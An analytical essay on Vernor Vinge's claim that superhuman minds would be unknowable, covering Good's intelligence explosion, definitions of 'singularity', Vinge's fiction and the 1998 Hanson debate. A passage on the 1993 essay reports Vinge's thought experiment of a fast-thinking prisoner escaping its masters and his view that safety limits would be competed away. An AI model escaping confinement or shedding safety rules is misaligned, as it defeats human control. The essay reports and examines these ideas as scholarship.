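# Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, and that technological progress would become harder to predict

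## The claim and the terms it uses

Vernor Vinge used the phrase "technological singularity" to mean the creation of minds more intelligent than any human, after which people's earlier models of the future would fail. Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the idea at a symposium sponsored by NASA in March 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected such minds within thirty years and said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030.

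Others had predicted very intelligent machines before Vinge. He added a claim about how much humans could understand, which he defended in a strong and a mild form. The strong claim is that superhuman minds, and the world they make, would be unknowable to human beings. The mild claim is that the progress such minds make would be qualitatively less understandable than past progress. Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge called the mild claim "still very credible" and admitted that his intuition continued to favour the strong one.

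The two claims differ in content as well as confidence. The strong claim is that human beings could not get the knowledge, however hard they worked at it. Showing that nobody has the knowledge today does not establish that. The mild claim is a comparison, so it needs a baseline. People did not foresee most past inventions, and most people do not understand the ones they use every day, so the mild claim holds only if superhuman progress would be harder to foresee and understand than this, and the difference would be one of kind. Vinge gave no measure for "qualitatively", but on one reasonable reading, progress would be qualitatively less understandable if no amount of study were enough to understand it. A mobile phone would not meet this standard for an engineer from 1900, who would be baffled at first but could learn how it works after some years of study.

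A superhuman mind is an artificial or enhanced mind that exceeds the best humans across intellectual work generally. A program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman at chess, but that alone does not make it a superhuman mind. Current AI systems surpass the best people in some fields and fall short in others, so they provide only partial evidence about Vinge's claim.

### Two earlier texts

Vinge chose the word "singularity" by analogy with its use in mathematics and physics. In 1993 he quoted an earlier use of the word for technological progress, from Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the Hungarian-American mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. This progress, Ulam wrote, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the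 race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. Ulam put no quotation marks around the remark and did not say which of them made it, although later writers, including Vinge, have credited it to von Neumann. The remark is about how much life will change, with no reference to machines more intelligent than people, and Vinge himself thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind.

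Vinge also quoted an argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though Vinge and others cite it as 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

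Good's argument has a gap at its middle step. A machine that can design a slightly better machine sets off an explosion only if the designers' ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of the next improvement. If the easy improvements come first, the process may slow down instead. More than forty years after Good wrote, Sandberg (2009) surveyed the field's mathematical models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and still found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could happen.

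Good's argument is about ability and speed, so even a complete version would not show that the results are unknowable. Vinge agreed with the argument but went further by claiming unknowability, which he supported mainly by comparing the arrival of superhuman minds to the rise of humans among the other animals.

### What people mean by "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The best-known examples involve infinity, such as 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. But the absolute value function, |x|, also has a singular point at zero, where its graph has a sharp corner. The slope jumps from −1 to +1 there, while the value stays finite. Vinge meant something closer to this second kind. In 1998 he described a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description, and he denied that anything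 need become infinite. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) repeated the point and added an analogy with physics, where a singularity is a place at which the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". That wording is comparative, so it is closer to the mild claim than to the strong one.

Other writers have used the word "singularity" for different things. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom each tried to classify these meanings, and both classifications figured in a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them.

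Sandberg distinguished three meanings of "singularity". In a transcension, people become something more than human, by enhancing themselves or by moving their minds into computers. An inflexion point is the moment when progress begins to slow down after speeding up for a long time. A prediction horizon is a date past which people cannot predict or understand much of what goes on. In his reply to the debate, Vinge accepted the prediction horizon as part of what he had meant by the word.

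The inflexion point shows how little these ideas need have in common. In his later survey Sandberg gives a simple equation for it:

X′ = r(K − X)X

Here X is the amount of knowledge at a given time, X′ is the speed at which it grows, K is the most that anyone could ever know, and r is a constant that sets the pace. While X is small, knowledge grows almost exponentially. Growth is fastest at the inflexion point, where X is half of K, and then slows towards zero as X approaches K. Anyone who knew r, K and today's X could calculate the entire curve in advance. A singularity of this sort would be a great event in history, but its timing would be easy to predict. In practice nobody knows K, which is a good reason to doubt any particular date.

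Bostrom also distinguished three ideas, and his list is closer to Vinge's own position. Verticality means very fast technological progress. Superintelligence means that minds well beyond the human level exist. Unpredictability means that no one could know what the world would be like afterwards. Vinge appeared to believe in all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true but the third did not, people should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. He thought this question was purely verbal but worth settling, and he regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition.

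Being faster and more intelligent than humans does not by itself make a mind unpredictable. A satellite moves far faster than a city bus, but it is much easier to say where the satellite will be at noon tomorrow. Similarly, someone who hires an accountant cannot say which deductions the accountant will find, but can be fairly confident that the tax return will be ready on time and that the tax bill will be lower than an amateur would have managed. These examples do not prove that superhuman minds would be predictable, but the claim that they would be unpredictable needs an argument beyond their speed and intelligence.

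Vinge's replies fit this analysis fairly well. His 1993 essay treats superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and in 1998 he called verticality a plausible side effect of creating it. He called the unknowability of superhumans both a claim and a conjecture. His use of "singularity" therefore best matches the creation of superhuman minds, after which earlier models of the future fail. The strong and mild claims differ on how completely those models fail.

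Unpredictability can also occur without the other two. Sandberg notes that human experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting even without a singularity. If forecasters in a world of superhuman minds were wrong about the state of things thirty years ahead, we would learn little from their error, because forecasts that far ahead have generally been wrong already.

### Faster minds and different minds

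Vinge distinguished two meanings of "more intelligent than human." By weak superhumanity he meant a human-like mind that is merely faster. He illustrated it with a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. For each week that passes for the masters, the prisoner has about 19,000 years to plan an escape. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what more, but suggested by analogy that even if a dog's mind ran at very high speed, a thousand years of a dog's life would not add up to any human insight.

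The strong claim depends on the second kind of mind, the strongly superhuman one. A weakly superhuman mind would have human thoughts, so a patient reader with a record of them could follow any given page. It would produce 19,000 years of thinking every week, so people would miss most of it, but they could choose which parts to read. Vinge suspected that a strongly superhuman mind would have some thoughts that people could not learn to understand.

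### Prediction, and understanding after the fact

Predicting an event means giving it, before it happens, a probability better than an uninformed guess. The prediction does not have to be certain. For example, if one of two candidates in an election has a steady lead in the polls, a forecaster who gives the leader an 80 per cent chance of winning has made an informative prediction without knowing who will win.

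One simple way to score forecasts of this kind is to take the probability given to a candidate, subtract it from 1 if the candidate wins or from 0 if the candidate loses, and square the result. Lower scores are better. Somebody who knows nothing and always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. Somebody who answers 80 per cent and is right in eight elections out of ten scores 0.04 in those eight and 0.64 in the other two. The average is 0.16, so this forecaster knows something. The strong claim, taken literally, is that nobody could beat 0.25 on any question about a superhuman world. The mild claim allows that people could still beat it, but by a smaller margin or on fewer questions than before.

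Understanding after the fact is the ability to follow or explain a result once it exists, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. A crossword solver may fail to solve a clue, then look at the printed answer and see at once why it fits. People can also predict something without understanding it. A sailor can read the time of tomorrow's high tide from a tide table without any idea of how the moon and sun produce it. Because prediction and understanding can each occur without the other, evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

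Vinge's wording shifts between understanding and prediction. In 1998 he stated the mild claim in terms of progress being less "understandable", but in the same set of replies he accepted the prediction horizon, which also concerns foresight. His 2005 talk puts "knowable" and "predictable" side by side, separated by a slash. The difference matters for testing the claim. Suppose a machine produced a discovery nobody had expected, and specialists understood it within a month. Whether this counts for or against Vinge depends on whether he meant prediction or understanding.

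### What there is to know, and who might know it

Predictability also depends on what is being predicted. The content of a discovery is the hardest thing to predict, even without superhuman minds, because anybody who could describe next year's discovery in full detail would already have made it. The outcome of a contest is much easier to predict. A club tennis player facing a professional has no idea where the next serve will land but has every reason to expect to lose. The overall rate of progress can also be predictable when the details are not. Shoppers rely on this when they put off buying a computer because next year's models will have more memory, even though they don't know how the manufacturers will fit it in.

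Knowing what it is like to be a certain kind of mind is different from being able to predict its behaviour. A person deaf from birth can learn the physics of sound, and can predict which concerts will sell out, without knowing what a violin sounds like. Bostrom argued that people might similarly be quite unable to imagine a superhuman mind's experience and still predict many aspects of its behaviour. If he is right, the strong claim could be true of superhumans' experience but false of much of their behaviour.

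The last variable is who is trying to know, since "unknowable to humans" is a much stronger claim about a civilisation with good instruments than about one person working alone. A national weather service, with thousands of instruments and a very large computer, can often predict whether it will rain on Thursday, which one person looking at the sky cannot do. A society also holds knowledge that no single member has. No one engineer could design every part of an airliner, yet manufacturers build airliners, and investigators can usually find out why one crashed.

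This boundary is hard to draw in Vinge's own account. In 1993 he listed close links between people and computers as one route to superhuman intelligence, and in 2005 he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If a society with its machines is already more than human in some respects, it may be able to understand things that none of its members could understand alone. But if the machine helping them is itself a superhuman mind, people who ask it to explain what other superhuman minds are doing would need some way to check that the explanation is true, even if they find it clear. Otherwise they would have to take the machine's word for it.

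## Vinge's 1993 essay and the stories behind it

Vinge's claim began as a difficulty in writing fiction. In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!" In his 2005 talk, Vinge described its hero as a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. The natural sequel was a story about the first human being to receive a similar boost, but John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, refused it. In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang quotes Campbell's note: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in a collection of his stories, according to an article on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. Accounts differ on whether he had sent Campbell a finished story or only proposed one.

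An author can write the thoughts of a chimpanzee with human intelligence because the author has human intelligence too. A human character whose intelligence was raised by the same amount would be more intelligent than the author.

James Wallace Harris, a blogger, calls Campbell's refusal silly in Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025). Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed, and had already printed *Slan*, A. E. van Vogt's novel about superhumans. Harris finds other examples easy to imagine too. In *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation turns a janitor into a genius who learns languages and does brilliant academic work. In *Beggars in Spain*, genetic engineers produce people who need less sleep and so have more time to learn.

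These examples do not really answer Campbell. By Harris's own description, the janitor reaches the top of the existing human range, and the sleepless people mainly gain extra hours. An author can write characters like these by taking longer than they do, such as spending a week on a reply the character gives in a second. This works for weak superhumanity, where the mind is merely faster, but not for a thought the author could never have had.

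Writers who have gone further have usually kept the superhuman mind from doing much, as in several cases Chiang gives. In J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), generally considered the first novel on the subject, the superhuman boy dies before he can act. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Man Who Evolved" (1931), the superhuman plans to conquer humankind but degenerates before he can try. The superhumans in Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) mostly hide, and finally choose to die rather than fight the whole planet.

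Vinge kept trying to write about superhuman minds after the refusal. The blog Ramshackle Vampire (2012) points out that characters with enhanced intelligence conquer their worlds, or threaten to, in his novel *Grimm's World* (1969) and his novella "True Names" (1981). Leggiere (1998) quotes a passage from *True Names...And Other Dangers* in which the human that the hero used to be is now "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". Vinge conveys how big the new mind is without describing any of its thoughts. Leggiere also quotes Vinge's view that writers could at best "creep up on the Singularity and hang ten on its edge".

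### The black hole and the broken model

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. In January 1983 he published a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reproduces its central passage. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, Vinge wrote, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this prospect already troubled some science-fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

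The comparison with a black hole can mean two things. It can refer to the centre, where, according to general relativity, the curvature of space-time becomes infinite and the equations stop giving usable answers. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory is incomplete and that a better one would describe what happens there. It can also refer to the event horizon, the boundary around the black hole. The equations still work there, but nothing that crosses the horizon can send a signal back, so an observer outside cannot find out what happened to it.

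The *Omni* piece refers to the centre of a black hole. But in Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge explained the comparison by saying that only a few types of information can get out of a black hole, which fits the horizon better. In general relativity, these are its mass, electric charge and spin. They are enough for astronomers to calculate the orbits of nearby stars, even though nobody can see inside. The black hole is a weaker image of unknowability than it first appears, because if superhuman minds were like this, people might still be able to forecast, for example, how much electricity they would use without knowing what they were thinking.

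By 1987 Vinge was also using the metaphor he preferred in his later replies. In *Re: What is the singularity?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, quotes Vinge's description of the singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Freezing water is a simple example. Somebody who had only ever seen liquid water could cool it from 20 degrees to 5 and find that it still poured. At zero it would freeze, and everything they knew about pouring would stop being useful. The change would surprise them, but anyone could then learn how ice behaves.

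So a model can fail without the result being unknowable. The strong claim also requires that people could never learn the new model, a premise Vinge supplied in his fiction. In the stories collected as *Across Realtime*, devices called "bobbles" cut a few people off from time, and when they come out everybody else has vanished. The Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity*, a chapter from a book by the American writer Stewart Brand, describes how the survivors work out what happened. The remaining records show innovations that used to take years arriving in months and then in days, until the records stop. The characters define the singularity almost exactly as Vinge did, but they add that the new models "are beyond our intelligence". This addition is the strong claim, and the plot cannot test it because the superhumans never appear.

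Vinge sometimes made the strong claim in his own voice too. Elon University's profile of him includes a remark, quoted by the journalist Kevin Kelly, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

### A galaxy with superhumans at the edge

A writer who accepts the strong claim has trouble setting stories on Earth after superhuman minds appear there, because they would have to involve minds the writer can't understand. Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) avoids this problem by confining such minds to one part of the galaxy. In *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, a Gizmodo interview from about twenty years later, he explained that the novel makes the singularity a matter of space rather than time.

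The galaxy in the book has four regions, called Zones of Thought, where the laws of physics differ. In the Unthinking Depths, even human-level intelligence is impossible. The Slow Zone allows minds like ours, but nothing there can travel faster than light. Ships in the Beyond can, but superhuman minds can exist only in the Transcend, at the galaxy's edge. A human character can therefore live in the Beyond at the same time as the superhumans, trade and quarrel with characters of roughly human ability, and still be understandable to readers. Vinge called the assumption behind the Zones "magical", so they show how he solved a plot problem and are not evidence about real superhuman minds.

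Even so, some superhumans have to speak to the human characters, and Vinge gave them familiar motives. In the same interview he described a scene in which the humans ask a superhuman for help against the Blight, a destructive power spreading through the galaxy. It refuses, much as a homeowner who fears a shooting match might avoid confronting a neighbour who poisons the plants. Vinge called the Blight a "bottom feeder" that lives at the boundary of the Transcend. He imagined much stranger beings further out, including some like superintelligent plants, but the plot depends on the ones that people can talk to or fight.

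*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) has no superhumans. It takes place in the Slow Zone. Vinge explained in 1998 that technical progress there levels off after a few hundred years, and that people remember our time as an "era of failed dreams".

Other writers have tried to tell stories that continue through the singularity. In the Lightspeed interview, Vinge called Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, which runs from about the 2010s to the 2070s, probably the most courageous attempt. He recalled Stross saying that by the time the story reached the 2070s, he was no longer seriously claiming that the real singularity would be like that.

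### The argument of the 1993 essay

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) opens with four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. All but the biological route depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his thirty-year forecast largely on how steadily hardware had been improving. This part of the argument is about whether and when superhuman minds will exist, and has no direct bearing on how much people could know about them.

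However, the route does affect who would be left behind. Vinge said in the Lightspeed interview that people who had amplified their own intelligence would find the later world intelligible, although "the likes of you and me" would not. A friend of his who worked in robotics accepted all his claims except unintelligibility, because the friend intended to increase his own intelligence too. So Vinge's claim that the superhuman world would be unknowable to humans must refer to those who have not amplified their intelligence.

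Vinge wrote that animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try things out in the real world. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring about a change as radical as the one from animals to humans.

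Humans differ from animals in more than speed, though. When foxes spread into a colder country, their fur thickens over many generations because the foxes with thin fur tend to die. A person going there packs a coat. The person is much quicker, but can also think about a winter that has not happened yet, which natural selection cannot do. Vinge's comparison works only if superhuman minds have some new ability as significant as this one, but in this passage he describes only a faster version of an ability humans already have.

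Speed would still make forecasting harder. Vinge expected that developments once thought a million years away would probably happen within a century. Taken literally, this means progress at 10,000 times the expected pace. A forecaster who could see ten years ahead at the old pace could see about nine hours ahead at the new one. People would miss most discoveries, as they would miss most of the thoughts of a mind that was merely faster than theirs. But they could still learn to understand any one discovery, so speed alone does not establish even the mild claim.

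After discussing the speed of change, Vinge turned to what can be known, and said that people would have to discard their models. His evidence was the experience of "hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology might do. They had felt "an opaque wall across the future", and it was getting closer. Writers had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now even an empire that covered only the solar system seemed to belong to the time beyond the wall. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind.

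The wall is weak evidence because whether writers see it depends partly on what they already believe. Writers who expect superhuman minds within thirty years and think no human can describe them will find it hard to write about the next century, but writers who doubt either claim may not. Vinge reported that some of his colleagues felt there was a wall, but he did not say how many, or how well their earlier extrapolations had turned out.

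He then considered whether people could avoid the singularity, and whether it might never happen. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most scientists believed. If so, the hardware of the day might have been ten billion times too weak. Vinge accepted that progress might then level off. But he thought that if superhuman minds were possible at all, someone would build them, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage too great to give up.

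He also did not think that people could keep such a mind locked up. To illustrate this, he used the example of a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his masters. Vinge did not know how the prisoner would get out, but he had "little doubt" that he would. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would leave it less capable, so competition would favour machines without them. These are forecasts about how superhuman minds would behave and which of them would spread. They may be wrong, but if the strong claim were literally true, nobody could usefully make such forecasts.

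The end of the essay bears most directly on knowability. Vinge suggested that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying speeds, some far faster than speech or writing. Parts of a self could be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Even a human who wanted to live for ever would have to keep growing, because after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop". Vinge thought that our ideas of good and evil would not fit this world, because they assume separate, unchanging minds connected by slow links such as speech.

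Many everyday rules make the same assumption. "One person, one vote" is clear as long as nobody can make a thousand copies of themselves before an election and merge them afterwards. If a borrower splits into three, the bank has to decide who owes the money. These problems would arise however fast the minds think, so they support the claim of a change in kind better than the argument from speed does.

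It still doesn't show that such a world would be unknowable. Companies already merge, divide and change size, and lawyers have rules for deciding who takes over the debts when a company splits up. Investors can estimate whether a merged company will make money. The rules for companies are more complicated than the rules for individual people, as Vinge's later metaphor would lead us to expect. He also described these features of superhuman minds in ordinary English, which is some evidence that people can know about them in outline.

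### What a novelist needs and what a forecaster needs

A novelist writing a scene in which the world's funniest comedian performs has to think of jokes as good as the comedian's, or else describe the audience laughing and leave the jokes out. The manager of a theatre that books the same comedian only needs a good estimate of ticket sales. The manager can make one without being funny, because last year's tour is a reasonable guide.

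Campbell's refusal and the opaque wall are evidence that superhuman minds are hard to write fiction about, but they don't show that forecasting would fail as well. A novelist has to describe the mind's motives, conversation and actions in detail. A forecaster may need only the probability of some outcome, such as the mind escaping from confinement, and Vinge was willing to give a view on that.

The two problems overlap when the outcome depends on what the superhuman mind wants. A theatre manager can predict ticket sales because comedians usually turn up for their shows. If this comedian might quit without warning, last year's sales figures would be much less useful. Likewise, a forecaster who has no idea what a superhuman mind wants will struggle with any question that depends on its aims. The neighbour in *A Fire Upon the Deep* behaves believably because Vinge gave it a human motive. A real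 superhuman mind need not have one, so a convincing novel about superhumans would tell us very little about what they would really be like.

In 2001 Vinge gave another reason for thinking that the later world would be "in some sense unknowable". He said that the creative impetus would no longer come from us, in a passage that the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes from the magazine *Locus*. This is a good reason to expect surprises, because people who take no part in a project usually know less about what it will produce. To conclude that the later world would be unknowable, Vinge would again need the premise that humans could not learn superhuman ideas, which he illustrated with a goldfish that nobody could teach about the modern world.

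Vinge still speculated about superhumans. In 1998 he told his critics that he enjoyed doing so, and that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came gradually. He described the Zones as a playing field on which he could try out different possibilities. He also suggested that people might mistake a superhuman mind for a force of nature, and that the Zones themselves might be an example. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists later talks called "Species of Mind" and "Group Minds".

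In *Talk for USENIX'05* (Vinge, 2005), Vinge warned computer professionals against extrapolating trends or relying on any single grand projection. He advised them to work out several credible scenarios and watch for signs of which one was coming true. For example, a company that doesn't know next year's oil price can decide in advance what it would do if the price doubled or halved. Vinge conceded that no set of scenarios would cover every surprise.

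## The goldfish comparison: Hanson's objection and Vinge's answer

In most of Vinge's conversations about the singularity, the most common objection was that nobody could build a mind equal to a human one. But in his replies to the 1998 debate Hanson organized, Vinge remarked that participants most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it, so he asked people to concentrate on Vinge's version. Hanson (1998) announced in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that each commentator could write up to 1,500 words. He invited I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, but none of them commented. The commentators included Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Hanson, along with the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin.

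After Vinge replied to the commenters, the debate moved to the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Anybody could join in for two weeks from 6 September. A selection of fifteen messages (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes two replies from Vinge. The 2013 anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted comments by Hanson and seven of the others.

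### What the comparison means

Hanson paraphrased Vinge's view as the claim that posthumans, the superhuman minds that might come after us, are as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. The goldfish comparison was Vinge's own.

Some of the other phrases Hanson quoted, including "completely unknowable", come from *Singular Visionary*, Kelly's (1995) interview with Vinge in *Wired*. In it, Vinge made his usual comparison with the rise of humans among the animals, but did not name a particular species. He also discussed why we see no other intelligent life in the universe, including the theory that other civilisations had become too weird for anyone to interact with. Hanson wrote as though Vinge had settled on this theory, but Vinge said only that it had gained a lot of weight in his mind. By his 1998 replies, he thought that civilisations destroying themselves would explain the silence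 better.

Vinge later explained the goldfish by contrasting it with Mark Twain. Somebody with a time machine could bring Twain to the twenty-first century and explain our world to him, and he would catch up in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge was still using the comparison in 2008, when he told Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon.

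Both examples are about understanding after the fact, and Twain is in much the same position as an engineer from 1900 who comes across a mobile phone.

However, the comparison gives no reason to think we would be in the goldfish's position rather than Twain's. A superhuman mind might be far ahead of us and still able to explain itself to us. To rule that out, Vinge needed to say why the goldfish fails to understand us and why we would fail in the same way.

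### Hanson's objection

Hanson offered a different account of the goldfish. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. How well one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly, and on how much it knows about minds.
2. Goldfish do not understand us mainly because they seem unable to think abstractly at all.
3. Humans can think abstractly, and they have sciences that study minds, such as neuroscience, computer science and the study of animal behaviour.
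4. So humans can understand a good deal about many kinds of mind, including minds much more capable than their own.

Hanson argued against the idea that all minds stand on one ladder of intelligence, and that none can understand a mind several rungs above it. Based on theories of language, logic and computation, he thought there was something more like a single large step, from systems that can do a few things to systems that are general. A pocket calculator will never play chess, however fast it runs, while a programmable computer can do arithmetic, play chess and run programs that nobody had thought of when it was built. Hanson suggested that language gave our ancestors a similar generality, perhaps because people in large tribes had to keep track of who had said what about whom. Other animals have impressive skills, but very little ability to abstract from their experience or communicate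 it.

On this account, we could understand what sort of mind a superhuman mind was even if it exceeded us in speed, memory and skill as much as we exceed goldfish, because we would already have taken the step that goldfish have not.

Hanson had tried out the argument on the list that July. *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998) described a "zoo of possible minds" that people can imagine with existing concepts. They can ask when each kind will become possible, who would want to build it, and which kinds would do well in competition. If superhuman minds were incomprehensible, creatures from outside this zoo would have to appear before the world had got far in filling it, and they would have to be the important ones. Hanson thought this would be a terrible failure for the sciences of mind. He admitted he might have been "seduced" by the apparent generality of human language and computation.

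Hanson accepted that the best account of the most successful new minds might need concepts nobody has yet developed. But he saw little reason to think people could not develop them, or could not follow an explanation of them. He gave the example of quantum computers, which researchers had learned a great deal about in a few years of serious work. The example shows that people can get used to very strange ideas. But other people had those ideas first, so it does not show that we could follow every idea a superhuman mind might have.

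Hanson's conclusion is also fairly modest. A newspaper reader can know what a tax lawyer does, who hires one and roughly what it costs, without being able to follow a page of the lawyer's work. If Hanson is right, we could have this kind of knowledge about superhuman minds. That would contradict the strong claim but not the mild one, because a world full of work that we understood only in outline would be much less understandable than the world so far.

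A weakness of Hanson's argument is that it assumes abstract thought is the last big step. If we lacked some further ability as completely as goldfish lack abstraction, our sciences of mind would not have a name for it. Such an ability is only a possibility, and Vinge gave no example of one, but Hanson's argument does not exclude it.

Hanson also supported his case by claiming that some really stupid computer programs can understand almost anything that people explain to them in enough detail, which seems to me to prove too much.

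He mentioned CYC, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form that computers can reason with. Such a program can store the statement that Anna is Ben's aunt and work out that Ben is Anna's nephew, while knowing nothing about families except a few rules. If this counts as understanding, understanding a superhuman mind would not be much of an achievement.

Hanson's last point was that groups already understand things that none of their members do. A single person can handle only so much complexity, but Hanson saw no such limit for humanity as a whole. Sullivan, another commentator, went further, concluding on the list that the singularity had already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments go. His reason was that he had heard no one person could fully understand Microsoft Excel.

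Groups do well when a task divides into parts that one person can manage. A thousand clerks can count the votes in a national election because each can count one box and someone can add up the totals. But if a thousand people each read one page of a novel, they can't judge the whole book by pooling what they know. Likewise, a million goldfish would have understood Vinge's interview no better than one. Adding more individuals helps only if they can already understand the parts, and Hanson did not show that every superhuman idea could be divided into such parts.

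### The argument from universal computation

Sullivan had an argument that might rule out any further step above us. It starts with the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Turing proved that one such machine, now called a universal Turing machine, can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of the machine to imitate. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything that any step-by-step procedure can.

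Sullivan set out the argument in a mailing list message of July 1998, *Re: The Singularity*. A superhuman AI would be a computer program, so a universal Turing machine could run it. A person with enough paper and patience could follow that machine's rules by hand, and so could in principle go through every step of the AI's thinking. Sullivan wrote, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." Anyone who expects an AI to be beyond human understanding must therefore suppose that it does something no computer can do. Sullivan found this slightly incoherent but was not sure he could prove it inconsistent.

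Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, thought it presumptuous to assume that nothing could surpass humans as far as humans surpass other animals. Sullivan replied that it was no more presumptuous than assuming that no future programming language will be able to calculate more than the present ones. His reply is fair as a point about computation, because new languages make programs easier to write but do not add to what a computer can calculate. Leitl also said that if he could understand a superintelligence to any meaningful extent, either it would not be one or he would be its peer. This makes incomprehensibility part of the definition of "superintelligence", so it gives no evidence about what minds people might build.

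Sullivan said that people can compute anything "unless we run out of memory," but time is also a limit. If a program takes a thousand trillion steps a second and a person working by hand takes one, the person would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the program's work. Sullivan accepted that by the time people understood a superhuman mind in detail, the knowledge might be out of date. He compared this to an old processor trying to break the codes of a much newer one that changes them every day.

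Even unlimited time and paper would not be enough for people to understand a superhuman program, because a person can carry out a calculation without understanding it. A clerk could follow a book of rules for replacing rows of digits with other rows, and apply them correctly for years, without finding out that the digits stood for positions on a chessboard. Similarly, a laptop with enough extra memory is universal in Turing's sense, so it could run any program a superhuman AI could, but nobody would say that it therefore understood the AI. Sullivan's argument shows that people could simulate a superhuman program in principle, but it does not show that they could understand it.

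Sullivan pointed out that failing to predict the next century is nothing new, since people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. As he read Vinge, the fear was that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities. Sullivan thought that they could imagine a great many, and that whatever happened would very likely be explainable to them. In his comment for Hanson, he argued that all undamaged human beings and other thinking creatures can comprehend the same things, though he added that he might never know if he was wrong.

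### Are there ideas that no human could understand?

The physicist David Deutsch has tried to extend the argument from computation to understanding. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls human beings universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle create any explanation that any being could create. Like Sullivan, he thinks people can use computers to make up for another mind's advantage in speed or memory. But he does not think that running a program is enough for understanding. He argues that people come to understand something by guessing at an explanation and then criticising the guess, and that this process has no built-in limit.

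He also argues that believing part of the world is permanently beyond human explanation amounts to believing in the supernatural, because for us that part would be no different from one governed by magic. Past claims of this sort have a poor record. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn what the stars are made of, but within thirty years scientists were finding out by analysing starlight.

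The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). In his terms, a mind is cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce a concept of that thing. A rat's mind is closed to some things a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's to some things we can grasp. McGinn saw no reason to expect human minds to be open to everything.

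McGinn's main example was the connection between the brain and consciousness. People learn about their own consciousness by introspection, but they can't learn about brain cells that way, and observing a brain doesn't show them what pain feels like. McGinn concluded that neither introspection nor observation could give us a concept of whatever connects the brain and consciousness. The connection could be an ordinary part of nature that a different sort of mind would understand easily, and he did not think it was miraculous.

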